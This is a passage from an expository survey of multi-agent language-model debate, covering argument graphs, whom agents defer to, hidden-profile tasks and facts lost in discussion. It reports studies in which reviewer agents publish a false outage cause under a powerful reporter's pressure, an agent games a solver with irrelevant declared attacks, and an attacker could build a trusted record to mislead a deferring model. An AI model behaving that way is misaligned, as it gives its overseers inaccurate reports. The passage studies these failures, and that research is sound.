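Message 6's attack on message 2 is the only one in the example that doesn't come from the three rules. Without it, messages 2, 5 and 6 would survive, so the extension would contain the objection to 500 milliseconds instead of the proposal.

Across three of the five test projects, human raters scored ArgRE's justifications at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without the graph. The comparison favours ArgRE because the raters saw its graph and explanations but only a bare list of requirements from the other version. Agreement among the raters was also poor. The graph may have made the requirements less complete, since they satisfied 84.7% of the relevant regulatory clauses with it and 98.2% without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute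 most of the gap to details that were lost when later proposals replaced intermediate ones without restating them.

### Does the calculation improve decisions?

Han and colleagues tested argument graphs on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about human debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case or whether an online reply changed someone's mind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an argument for or against the proposed answer from each speaker's standpoint, then added a second layer of arguments that supported or attacked the first. It also rated every argument and link. Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, supplied the proposed answer's base score. A version of DF-QuAD with weighted links then computed the answer's final strength.

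| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Argument graph with Decider's base score | 78.4% |
| Decider alone | 77.0% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek deciding from the same graph and base score | 75.1% |
| Argument graph with a neutral base score of 0.5 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek alone | 74.4% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier graph method | 64.6% |

Most of the accuracy came from Decider's initial estimate, and the graph added 1.4 percentage points. With a neutral base score, the graph did worse than Decider alone and hardly better than DeepSeek alone. The second layer, which contains the replies to arguments, made almost no difference overall. Removing it lowered accuracy to 78.3%, a loss of about two correct answers.

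The graph helped most when Decider's confidence was low. In a debate on performance-enhancing drugs in sport, Decider gave a score of 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour would win over more of the audience. The graph raised the score to 0.526, giving the correct answer. Without two rebuttals to the opposing side's emotional anecdotes, the score would have risen to only 0.492. But when Decider's confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

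The solver used the graph better than DeepSeek, which scored 3.3 points lower with the same arguments, ratings and base score. This supports leaving the calculation to a program. It is weaker evidence that the graphs identify sound arguments, because most of the questions are about who won or who persuaded an audience, and the side with the better arguments sometimes loses.

Han and colleagues also used the grounded extension to sort conflicting web passages. A model scored each passage for credibility, and the more credible of two conflicting passages attacked the other. In one case, this eliminated a headline about a spicy pepper burning a hole in a man's oesophagus, because a higher-scoring passage said vomiting had caused the tear. DeepSeek then received all the passages, their scores and the list of survivors. This raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on a test set of conflicting sources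 with ten passages per question. When DeepSeek received the list of survivors without the scores, accuracy fell to 76.7%.

On two other test sets, the method gave no improvement over DeepSeek with the passages alone. Conflicts were rarer there, and every passage survived in 82% of the questions in one set and 94% in the other. When Han and colleagues applied the method only to questions where at least one passage failed to survive, it beat DeepSeek with the passages alone on all three sets. They chose this filter after analysing results from the same test sets, so it needs confirmation on new questions.

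Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* that debate is most valuable for questions with no answer key, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. In their system, CHAL, each agent keeps its position as a graph in which definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support an overall thesis. No claim can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If agent B gave a strength of 0.3 to the assumption that the log's clock was right, the strength of its claim that the failure came first could not exceed 0.3.

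With *n* claims and the default settings, the strength of the thesis is

average strength of the claims × *n* / (*n* + 1).

Agents try to raise their thesis strength when they revise their positions after cross-examination. One claim with a strength of 0.9 gives a thesis strength of 0.45, while four claims at 0.6 give 0.48. An agent can therefore gain by adding mediocre claims, unless its critics defeat them.

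A separate agent judges the exchanges by a chosen system of logic and ethics. Giovannelli and Kent report that this choice determined which way the agents' beliefs moved overall. This setup makes such values explicit and lets people compare them, but whether an argument survives then depends partly on which values someone chose.

### Can models tell what attacks what?

The main objection to all these systems is that a graph built on poor judgements about which arguments attack which can give the wrong verdict. If a model missed D's attack on C in the outage debate, both *c* and *a* would survive, and the agents would blame the vendor. A's explanation would also survive if the model missed B's attack on A. Missing only C's attack on B would not change the verdict.

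*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The models read short online debates and the play *Twelve Angry Men*, for which researchers had already mapped the attacks and supports, and ranked the arguments by strength without seeing the maps. The study compared these rankings with those of QuAD, a forerunner of DF-QuAD, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With simple instructions, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets. With worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, it reached 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play.

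These low correlations partly support using a solver, since the models had to estimate the strengths that QuAD computes as well as infer the graph. The objection is only about inferring the graph. When Sanayei and colleagues asked the models to list the attacks and supports, the best average F1 scores were 0.71 for the online debates and 0.59 for the play. An F1 score of 1 means that a model found every link and added no false ones. Without worked examples, the scores were only 0.31 and 0.36. A model with a 70% chance of finding each of the three attacks in the outage debate, independently of the others, would find all three only about a third of the time.

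The models also seem to have relied on the order of the conversation. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the online debates but left their links intact, the correlation for Llama 3 70B under the best instructions fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Newer models do better on a simpler task. Cunningham and colleagues took 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates and asked models whether one argument attacked the other, supported it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, matched the human labels in 74% of cases, compared with 21% for a small Llama model trained for such tasks. The human coders agreed with each other only 76.6% of the time, so the task itself may account for much of the remaining difficulty. If informed people cannot agree on whether one remark attacks another, a solver's definite answer does not reflect that uncertainty.

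Debating agents can avoid part of this problem by naming the argument they attack, as Sadowski and Chudziak's agents do. But an agent can also declare an attack that doesn't weaken its target. Suppose A labels its irrelevant remark about the vendor's three outages this year as an attack on *b*. If no other agent challenges the remark, the solver will count the attack as successful, and A's explanation will survive.

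Defenders of argument graphs reply that people can at least find and correct such a mistake. An engineer would see from the graph that A's explanation depends on an irrelevant remark and could delete that attack. In ArgRE, the solver then recalculates the result in under a second without running the debate again. The engineer could also add an argument that the agents had missed. With a majority vote, there is no comparable way to remove one bad reason and see how the result changes. Cheng and colleagues have not yet tested how well people use these options. In their main runs, only 40.9% of accepted requirements had a complete trail back to the original proposal.

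## What gives a critique authority

The sender of a message makes no difference in an argument graph unless the base scores include the sender's reliability. An agent can also ignore the sender if it can check the critique itself, but often it can't check. In the outage example, only agent D has seen the time-server record, so the other agents must decide whether to believe D.

### Five grounds for yielding

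Suppose an intern objects that the vendor cannot have caused the payment failure, and has a log in which the failure comes nine minutes before the vendor's outage. A vice-president who has never seen the log insists that the vendor was to blame. Another agent, the reviewer, has to write the official explanation. It might yield to one of them on any of five grounds.

A critique has the most authority when it rests on evidence that the reviewer can check. For example, an intern can point to a line in a log. Once the reviewer has read that line, the intern's rank and experience no longer matter, because the reviewer isn't relying on the intern's word.

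The reviewer might also defer to competence, the ability to get this kind of question right. The vice-president may have run payment systems for twenty years. That makes their opinion on whether such logs can be trusted worth hearing, but they can't know from experience what this log contains.

A record of being right is evidence of competence. If the vice-president correctly explained nine of the last ten outages, the reviewer has some reason to believe the explanation of the current outage, even without understanding it. That reason is weaker if the vice-president read the logs for those nine outages but not for this one.

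The vice-president's position may entitle them to decide what the company publishes or whether it keeps the vendor, but it has no bearing on when the payments failed. Senior people may know more on average, but a reviewer who defers to them for that reason is relying on their competence and could ask about it directly.

Finally, the reviewer might yield to confident wording. Confidence is informative only if speakers sound less sure when they are wrong, and language models can sound sure of anything. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four agents are asked what stays the same when a sound passes into a denser medium. Each gives a different answer: wavelength, resonance, direction or frequency. Only frequency is right, but all four present their answers as beyond dispute.

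A critic has *epistemic authority* when its evidence, competence or record of being right gives others reason to believe it. *Positional authority* is influence that comes from a title, a role label or power over others. Confident wording gives a critic neither kind of authority. For example, an intern with good evidence has epistemic authority, while a vice-president has positional authority because of the title.

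In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters for safety is how AI systems affect the people and agents around them. Some philosophers deny that these systems have justified beliefs or mean what they say, which might seem to rule out epistemic authority. In Marchal and colleagues' view, however, a system can give justified answers without understanding them, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They would base trust on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test and refute the system's claims, and on intellectual virtue.

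### The argument for deference

If the reviewer cannot open the log, it may still have a good argument for yielding to a critic:

1. The critic is more likely than I am to be right about this question.
2. I cannot check the critic's point myself.
3. So I should give up my answer and adopt the critic's.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far the agent's confidence should fall. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The agent's answer is right with probability *p*, the critic is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, then either the agent is right and the critic wrong, with probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the reverse, with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The probability that the agent is right, given the disagreement, is therefore

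*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

If an agent is 70% sure of its answer and a critic that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the probability that the agent is right falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, so it should switch. If the critic is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, so the agent should keep its answer but be less sure of it. The probability is exactly 50% when the agent's initial confidence equals the critic's accuracy, so the agent should switch if the critic is even slightly more likely to be right than it is.

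Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are rarely independent. This affects how much more likely one agent is to be right than the other when they disagree, but not which one. If their errors were independent, the 70% agent and the 90% critic would both be wrong 3% of the time. If they are both wrong 8% of the time instead, the critic alone is wrong in only 2% of cases and the agent alone in 22%, so when they disagree, the agent is right about 8% of the time.

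The calculation also assumes that the critic objects only when it judges the answer to be wrong. A critic prompted to find fault might object to 90% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones. Its objection should lower an agent's confidence in its answer only from 70% to about 67%, because the critic would probably have objected to a correct answer too. Judging the critic by the 90% figure alone would overstate its reliability.

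### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to an agent's own reasons once it accepts someone else as an authority. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's belief should replace those reasons. If an agent is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out itself, then adding its own reasons will make it do worse. Jennifer Lackey replies in "Experts and Peer Disagreement" (2018) that an expert is better understood as an adviser, whose opinion is strong evidence to be weighed with the rest, because someone who has set their own reasons aside has no way to notice when an authority says something absurd.

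The calculation above matches Lackey's view in form, because it includes the agent's own confidence *p*. In practice, the two views differ only when the agent is very sure of itself. Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time on every question. An agent that always defers is also right 90% of the time. Another agent keeps its own answer on the fifth of questions where it feels certain and defers on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.8% if it is right 99% of the time when it feels certain, but 86% if it is right only 70% of the time when it feels certain. So weighing is better than replacing only for an agent that is very likely to be right when it feels certain.

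### How a novice finds the expert

Both views assume that the agent knows who the authority is. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could know this when two experts disagree and the novice lacks the knowledge to judge what they say. He considered five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and the experts' track records.

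A novice comparing two experts may notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't, but the first may just be the better debater. Agreement among other experts is weak evidence if they all copied the same person. Credentials help only if the novice trusts whoever awarded them.

Goldman thought track records might be the most useful, because novices can often check predictions they could not have made. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can look up at the predicted time. In the outage example, the company could wait for the vendor's next outage and see whether payments fail again. Many questions that agents debate are never followed by an event that shows which agent was right.

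### Learning whom to trust from past answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which peers to trust without being told whose earlier answers were right. The model saw its peers' answers to five earlier questions and then their answers to a new one. In one example, three peers put the first day of spring in the United States on 1 April, 21 April and 21 May, while a fourth, George, said 21 March. A model that knows the date can infer that George is more reliable and rely on him for questions it finds harder.

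Small models did not rely much on their peers' track records by default. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B on mathematics and programming questions, rewarding them only for correct final answers. Each model had two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. In one test, the peers switched roles on the new question, so a model that relied on their records should have answered it wrongly. When the models could read their peers' reasoning, the switch changed their accuracy by no more than 5.4 percentage points, which suggests that they were judging the current answers and mostly ignoring the records.

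The trained models judged their peers' answers poorly when both were wrong. On mathematics, the trained Qwen model scored 86.5% when it could read both peers' reasoning and one peer was right, but 48.7% when both were wrong. When it saw only the peers' final answers, its score fell from 73.0% with one peer right to 5.4% with both wrong. Trained to answer the same questions without peers, it scored 64.9%, so with peers it missed many questions that it could have answered alone. Zhou and colleagues call this conformity. But one of the two peers was always right during training, so the models could easily have learned that the correct answer was always one of the two they saw. A model trained on some questions where both peers were wrong might have avoided this drop.

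The proposed remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. In one version it must also name the most trustworthy peer, and training rewards small models for naming the right one. In the second stage, the model sees this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. Because the model assesses the peers before it sees their new answers, a persuasive answer cannot influence that assessment.

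Zhou and colleagues tested the two-stage method on 40 difficult science questions, with four peers that all ran on the same model. One peer always gave the correct answer and the other three always gave wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 90.0% both alone and when it saw only the peers' current answers. With the two-stage method it scored 100%, a gain of four questions. Qwen 3-4B, a small model trained for the task, rose from 47.5% to 67.5%. GPT-5-mini fell from 87.5% to 85.0%, a difference of one question. The method helped less when the peers were four ordinary models of different strengths that weren't trying to mislead.

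Goldman's problem returns when models learn from unmarked answers, because a model has to know enough to judge the earlier answers. On the science questions, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable peer at least 90% of the time. Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, which most needed an expert, were the worst at finding one, succeeding 52.5% and 40.0% of the time when they saw only final answers. Guessing would give 25%.

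Five answers are also a short record. Suppose half of all peers are right 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A peer that has answered all five questions correctly has an 88% chance of being one of the better ones, but a peer that has answered four correctly has only a 56% chance. A peer's record on science questions might also be little help in predicting how it would do on a legal one.

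Trust based on a record becomes a weakness when the trusted peer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap after applying their method, so that the peer with the perfect record now gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash's score on the science questions fell from 97.5% to 35.0%, although it scored 90.0% when answering alone. This is close to what Lackey feared, since the model deferred to an authority on questions it could usually have answered correctly itself. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%, which suggests that it weighed the trusted peer's answer against its own reasoning. An attacker could exploit a model that defers as Gemini 3 Flash did by answering honestly to build a good record, then giving a wrong answer on a question that matters.

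### The vice-president and the intern, tested

A large experiment on positional authority used almost the same case as above. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces to study how agents that each do their own job properly can still break a company's rules together. In one workplace, a payment system has been down for 47 minutes because an internal update cut the available database connections from 200 to 20. An agent reports that an outside vendor caused the outage, and a second agent, the reviewer, must investigate and publish the official cause.

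The reviewer can open up to two of five records. The error log shows that the internal errors began about two minutes before the vendor's first error. On its status page, the vendor blames abnormal traffic from a partner. Opening a restricted record takes 20 simulated minutes, and the reviewer is supposed to close the case within 30.

Ma and colleagues varied only who made the false report. The reporter was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, a senior lawyer, an intern, or an agent with no title. Ten models released in 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 Reasoning, each played the reviewer in four jobs. Ma and colleagues ran each combination of model, job and reporter three times, for a total of 480 runs, or 120 for each kind of reporter.

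| Who blamed the vendor | Reviewer opened relevant evidence | Reviewer officially blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power over the reviewer | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Senior lawyer | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Intern | 97.5% | 1.7% |
| Agent with no title | 96.7% | 4.2% |

The difference between the vice-president and the intern is far too large to be due to chance. The effect recurred across models, but all 480 runs used the same outage, so the experiment doesn't show that it would be this large in other cases. The models varied a great deal. With the vice-president reporting, Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed the vendor in 8 of 12 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6, while four of the ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, never did.

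Almost all the false reports came from reviewers that had opened no relevant evidence. Of these 42 reviewers, 37 blamed the vendor, compared with only 2 of the 438 that had opened some. The reviewers chose whether to open evidence, so those that did may have been more sceptical to begin with. Still, the vice-president's claim had very little influence on reviewers that had seen evidence against it.

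Even among reviewers that opened some evidence, about 18% privately settled on a wrong cause, nearly always one other than the vendor. Reviewers published a wrong cause of any kind in 37.5% of runs with the vice-president and in roughly 20–25% of runs with the intern or the untitled agent. A good share of the errors therefore had nothing to do with authority.

The reviewers may have trusted the vice-president more, but the experiment also gave them a reason not to check. When the reporter had power over the reviewer, opening a restricted record added one point of "career risk" and publishing a correction added two. A reviewer could therefore skip a check to avoid the risk, without trusting the vice-president more. However, the reviewers also recorded a private opinion, and they published a cause they privately rejected in only 3 of the 480 runs. The most likely explanation is that power discouraged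 them from investigating, and that without evidence they believed what they had been told.

A company that measured only speed would not have noticed anything wrong. Reviewers facing the vice-president closed the case in 35.9 simulated minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 for the other reviewers, and missed fewer deadlines.

### Separating title from power

The vice-president had both a title and power over the reviewer. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues did 48 more runs in which either a vice-president or an engineer made the report, and the reporter either did or did not control the reviewer's staffing and evaluation. When the reporter had that control, reviewers published a wrong cause in 50.0% of runs with a vice-president and 58.3% with an engineer. Without it, the rates were 25.0% and 33.3%. Control over the reviewer therefore raised the error rate by 25 percentage points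 for both titles, while the vice-president's title lowered it by about 8 points.

This is weak evidence, partly because there were only 12 runs for each kind of reporter. When Ma and colleagues paired runs that differed only in power, the reviewer did worse with power in seven pairs, better in one, and the same in the rest. If power made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time (*p* = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. Two of the three models were included because they had been easily swayed in the main experiment, so the effect on a typical model is probably smaller. The third, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the right cause every time.

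### Role labels

Designers often give agents titles such as "expert" or "supervisor" without giving them any power. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested the effects of such labels. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of text was better, over 12 alternating turns. The first was labelled "General Public", and the second had one of nine labels suggesting formal position (judge, foreman, management), personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) or expertise (specialist, expert, attorney). Both agents ran on GPT-4o (2024) or DeepSeek R1 (early 2025).

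Choi and colleagues measured how often the public agent's choice matched the one the titled agent made after its first message. On the first of two test sets, when the titled agent was an "expert", agreement rose from 70.0% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and from 82.5% to 92.5% for DeepSeek R1 between turns 1 and 4, then changed little. The public agent mostly moved towards the titled agent, but it did not follow when the titled agent rated the two texts equally, as GPT-4o often did in that role.

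The paper concludes that labels of expertise and respect have more influence than labels of formal position. Its figures support this for GPT-4o, where agreement on the first test set rose by about 8 points with expertise and respect labels and by about 2 points with position labels. They do not support it for DeepSeek R1, where agreement rose by an average of about 10 points with either position or expertise labels. On the second test set, it rose slightly more with position labels.

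Good arguments could also raise agreement, so Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took conversations between two public agents and changed the second agent's label but none of the text. With DeepSeek R1 on the first test set, two public agents agreed in 93.8% of cases at the start and 98.8% by turn 4. When the second agent was labelled an "expert", agreement started lower, at 85.0%, and reached the same 98.8%. The label made the second agent more likely to differ from the first, which then came to agree with it. With GPT-4o, two public agents reached 98.8% agreement, but a public agent and an "expert" reached only 70.0%.

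Choi and colleagues therefore attribute the influence of labels less to deference than to the behaviour of the agents that hold them. An agent with an impressive title keeps its position while the other agent is flexible, so the discussion ends nearer the titled agent's view. This fits a small test by Ma and colleagues, in which a title without power did not increase error. The reporter's claim in that test was the same whatever its title, so the title could not make the reporter more stubborn. Neither result shows how the influence of a label compares with that of several peers who agree.

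These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the public agents were wrong to give way. Choi and colleagues chose such questions so that two agents could not agree simply because both had found the correct answer.

### Claims to be competent

When no track record is available, a system may ask agents how good they are. Ma and colleagues tested this in another simulated workplace, where a coordinating agent read three reviewers' accounts of their own ability and chose one to review a contract. The contract allowed customer data to be processed in any country, which broke company policy. Only the legal reviewer could open the policy documents.

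In 149 of 240 runs on the same contract, the coordinator chose a reviewer without access to the policy. The share of such choices ranged from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3. A general analyst received 57.1% of the work and caught the clause in 35.4% of its reviews, while the legal reviewer received 37.9% and caught it in 84.1%. Nine of the ten models were also in the outage experiment, and the tenth was Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from 2024.

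The deadline seems to have mattered more than boasting. The general analyst's description of its own ability was about right on average, and the commercial reviewer, which exaggerated the most, received little of the work. Ma and colleagues had told the coordinator that it would be judged mainly on meeting a 12-hour deadline, and had prompted the legal reviewer to say it needed several days. When they relaxed the deadline, the share of wrong choices fell from 76.7% to 20.0%. Giving the coordinator a written list of the reviewers' verified abilities reduced that share by only 23.3 percentage points. The coordinator may have identified the expert but passed it over because of the deadline.

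The approving agent was even less able to judge the review, because the summary it received had no field for the reviewer's identity. It could tell who had done the review in only 9 of the 240 runs. Even so, the whole chain failed in only 6 runs, with the wrong reviewer, no warning in the summary and a signed contract.

### Checking before publishing

If power works by discouraging investigation, telling reviewers to respect rank less may not help much. Ma and colleagues changed the procedure instead. In the repaired version of the outage workplace, the system independently checks the proposed cause against the evidence before it can enter the official record. In 20 new runs, no report blamed the vendor, and all 20 reports were complete. Even a vice-president's claim now needs evidence to enter the record, so the reviewer no longer has to decide whether to contradict a vice-president.

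The test used a single model, and how much the repair achieved depends on how often that model would have blamed the vendor without it. If the model did so at the 20% average rate from the main experiment, the chance of no false reports in 20 runs without the repair would be about 1%. If it was one of the four models that never blamed the vendor, the result would not be evidence that the repair worked. A fresh audit also found other faults in 8 of the 20 repaired runs, and Ma and colleagues classed all these faults as operational failures.

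The repair also needs evidence that settles the question, and the system must be able to access it. In the outage workplace, the logs were always available to anyone willing to take the time to read them.

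## Critique when each agent holds part of the facts

Agents can be equally good at reasoning but have read different things. In the outage example, agent B has the log and agent D has the time-server record. An agent that defers to an expert assumes that the expert is better at answering the question, but neither B nor D is the expert here. D's critique matters because it contains a fact that the others lack.

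Deferring is riskier when agents hold different facts than when they differ only in skill. If D had silently deferred to C's claim that the clock was slow, the group would have lost its only evidence that the clock was right. Agents with different facts should each state what they know before any of them defers.

A company could skip the debate if one agent could read every record. Often no single agent can, because the records are too long for one prompt or because access is restricted. In Ma and colleagues' contract test, for example, only the legal reviewer could open the company's policy.

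### The hidden profile

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem with a task now called a *hidden profile*. Suppose four agents must choose between two vendors, X and Y, and every point in a vendor's favour counts equally. All four know the same three points for Y, and each also knows one point for X that nobody else knows. Each agent counts three to one for Y, but the full count is four to three for X.

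If the agents voted before discussion, they would all choose Y, which is wrong. None of them has an obvious reason to object, so the useful critiques have to come from agents that prefer Y but know something against it. A debate in which each agent defends its own answer discourages such critiques.

Sharing only some of the facts may not help. After one agent reveals its point for X, the other three each know three points for Y and two for X, so they still favour Y. After two agents have spoken, the two silent ones are tied and the speakers still favour Y. No agent favours X until a third has spoken, and all four favour it only after the fourth has spoken.

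Shared facts are also more likely to come up, because more agents can mention them. If each agent has a 40% chance of mentioning each point it knows, independently of the others, a point that all four know has a 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, chance of coming up. A point that only one agent knows comes up 40% of the time, and all four points for X come up less than 3% of the time.

People find these tasks hard even with help. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 five-person groups ten minutes to choose one of three cities for a sporting event. In some groups GPT-4o, a 2024 model, acted as a facilitator, often asking quiet members by name what they knew. On average, these groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. But they chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for the other groups, a difference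 that could easily be due to chance.

If the groups had counted the pros and cons they mentioned, about 60% would have chosen the best city, with or without the facilitator. Many groups therefore mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but still chose another. Their choices were also more closely related to facts about the initial favourite than to facts about the other cities.

### Language models on hidden profiles

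In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks first posted in 2025. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and kept 57 of another 200 generated by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A task qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and, before any discussion, at most 20% of the time with only their own.

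In one task, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one of these facts:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
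- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by road. Working this out is harder than counting points, because the private facts have to be combined in pairs. A high river alone might not rule out the bridge, but it does if a dam is about to open. An agent that knows only about the truck has little reason to think it matters, so it may not mention it.

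Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time on average. When the facts were split among several agents, they were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, but this was 31 percentage points below its score with all the facts. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in a group, and the GPT-5 models did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

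Li and colleagues kept only tasks in which the shared facts point to the wrong answer, so these scores don't measure how often agents fail whenever facts are split among them. GPT-4.1 also screened most of the tasks, which is partly why its score with all the facts is high. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, which avoid this screening problem, GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% with all the facts and 23.3% after discussion. People scored 60.4% and 38.5%, a smaller gap.

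### Why the facts stay hidden

The agents might have failed to share the facts or failed to use them. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 of the tasks by making every agent share all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The starting scores are oddly low, given that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% after discussion on the full set, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks. Still, scores above 90% leave little doubt that these models can use the facts once they have them. The human groups, by contrast, often chose badly even after mentioning enough facts.

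Asking agents to share facts worked less well than forcing them to. On the three tasks written by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agents reached 36.7% accuracy when told that others might have different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything. Agents that failed tended to agree early on an option that the shared facts supported. Better models said when a peer's fact was new to them and asked for facts that might be missing.

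Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven. However, most group sizes had only five to seven tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes, so the tasks could explain the difference.

Telling one agent in a group of four to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An agent told to dissent may reveal a hidden fact, or may only make it harder for the others to settle on the right answer.

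Another procedure has two rounds in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on the 18 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7% and the smaller Flash-Lite 74.3%. The test does not separate the effect of sharing facts from the effect of criticising the leading option. But the required criticism gives agents that prefer that option a reason to mention the facts they know against it, which the group needs to solve a hidden profile.

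### Facts that disappear during discussion

A fact can also reach the group and then drop out of the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this using 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each background text into about 12 to 16 short facts and marked the ones that could change the answer as critical. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77% of the time.

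Each agent began with some of the facts and an assigned answer, and used them to write a post. Then, in each of three rounds, it read other agents' posts and updated its own. In the fully connected pattern, each agent read every other agent's post. In the chain, it read only its immediate neighbours' posts, and in the tree, it read the posts of the agent above it and those below it.

After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the posts still contained. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after round 3. The tree gave nearly the same results as the chain.

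| Model | Dilemmas, fully connected | Dilemmas, chain | News, fully connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

Before the discussion, these shares were all essentially 100%. Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost 60% to 85% of their critical facts. This overstates how much the agents forgot, because the measure divides the facts an agent kept by all the facts it either started with or now mentions. An agent that keeps all four of its original facts and learns four more scores 4/8, as though it had lost half.

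The design made some loss of facts likely. Agents had to fit each update into one paragraph, and after the first post they saw only the latest posts, without their original facts. If every agent left a fact out of one round, they could recover it only by guessing. But repeated rewriting does not explain most of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their posts on the news stories for three rounds without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in the fully connected discussion. Answering other agents may have left less room in the paragraph for facts.

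The facts that survived were less specific than those that were lost, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (broad statement). In the outage debate, "the log records the failure at 14:11" might become "there are doubts about the timing", which Agent C could not have answered by pointing to the clock.

Agents also became more alike in their answers. Wan and colleagues measured this with *entropy*,

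*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of agents giving each answer and the sum runs over yes and no. With logarithms to base 2, four agents split evenly have an entropy of 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.81, and unanimity gives 0. For GPT-4.1, the entropy fell steadily over the three rounds.

Some of this convergence probably came from the setup. The agents did not choose their starting answers, and many may have switched to the answer they would have given on their own. The final majority matched the same model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and pattern, compared with 50% by chance. Agents told to be stubborn kept more varied answers but lost about as many facts, so preserving disagreement is not enough to preserve the evidence.

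Mixing models does not seem to help much either. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts on the news stories, while separate, fully connected groups of each model averaged about 56%. Wan and colleagues nevertheless take the mixed group's result as a sign that diversity slows the loss.

Losing facts should lead to worse decisions, though the evidence for this is weaker. Wan and colleagues picked dilemmas where people nearly all agreed and a single model with the full text gave the right answer. The group's vote was wrong 19.2% of the time, but because the single model had got all of these cases right, the group could only match it or do worse. They also did not check whether the lost facts caused the errors.

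### Which faults do the most damage

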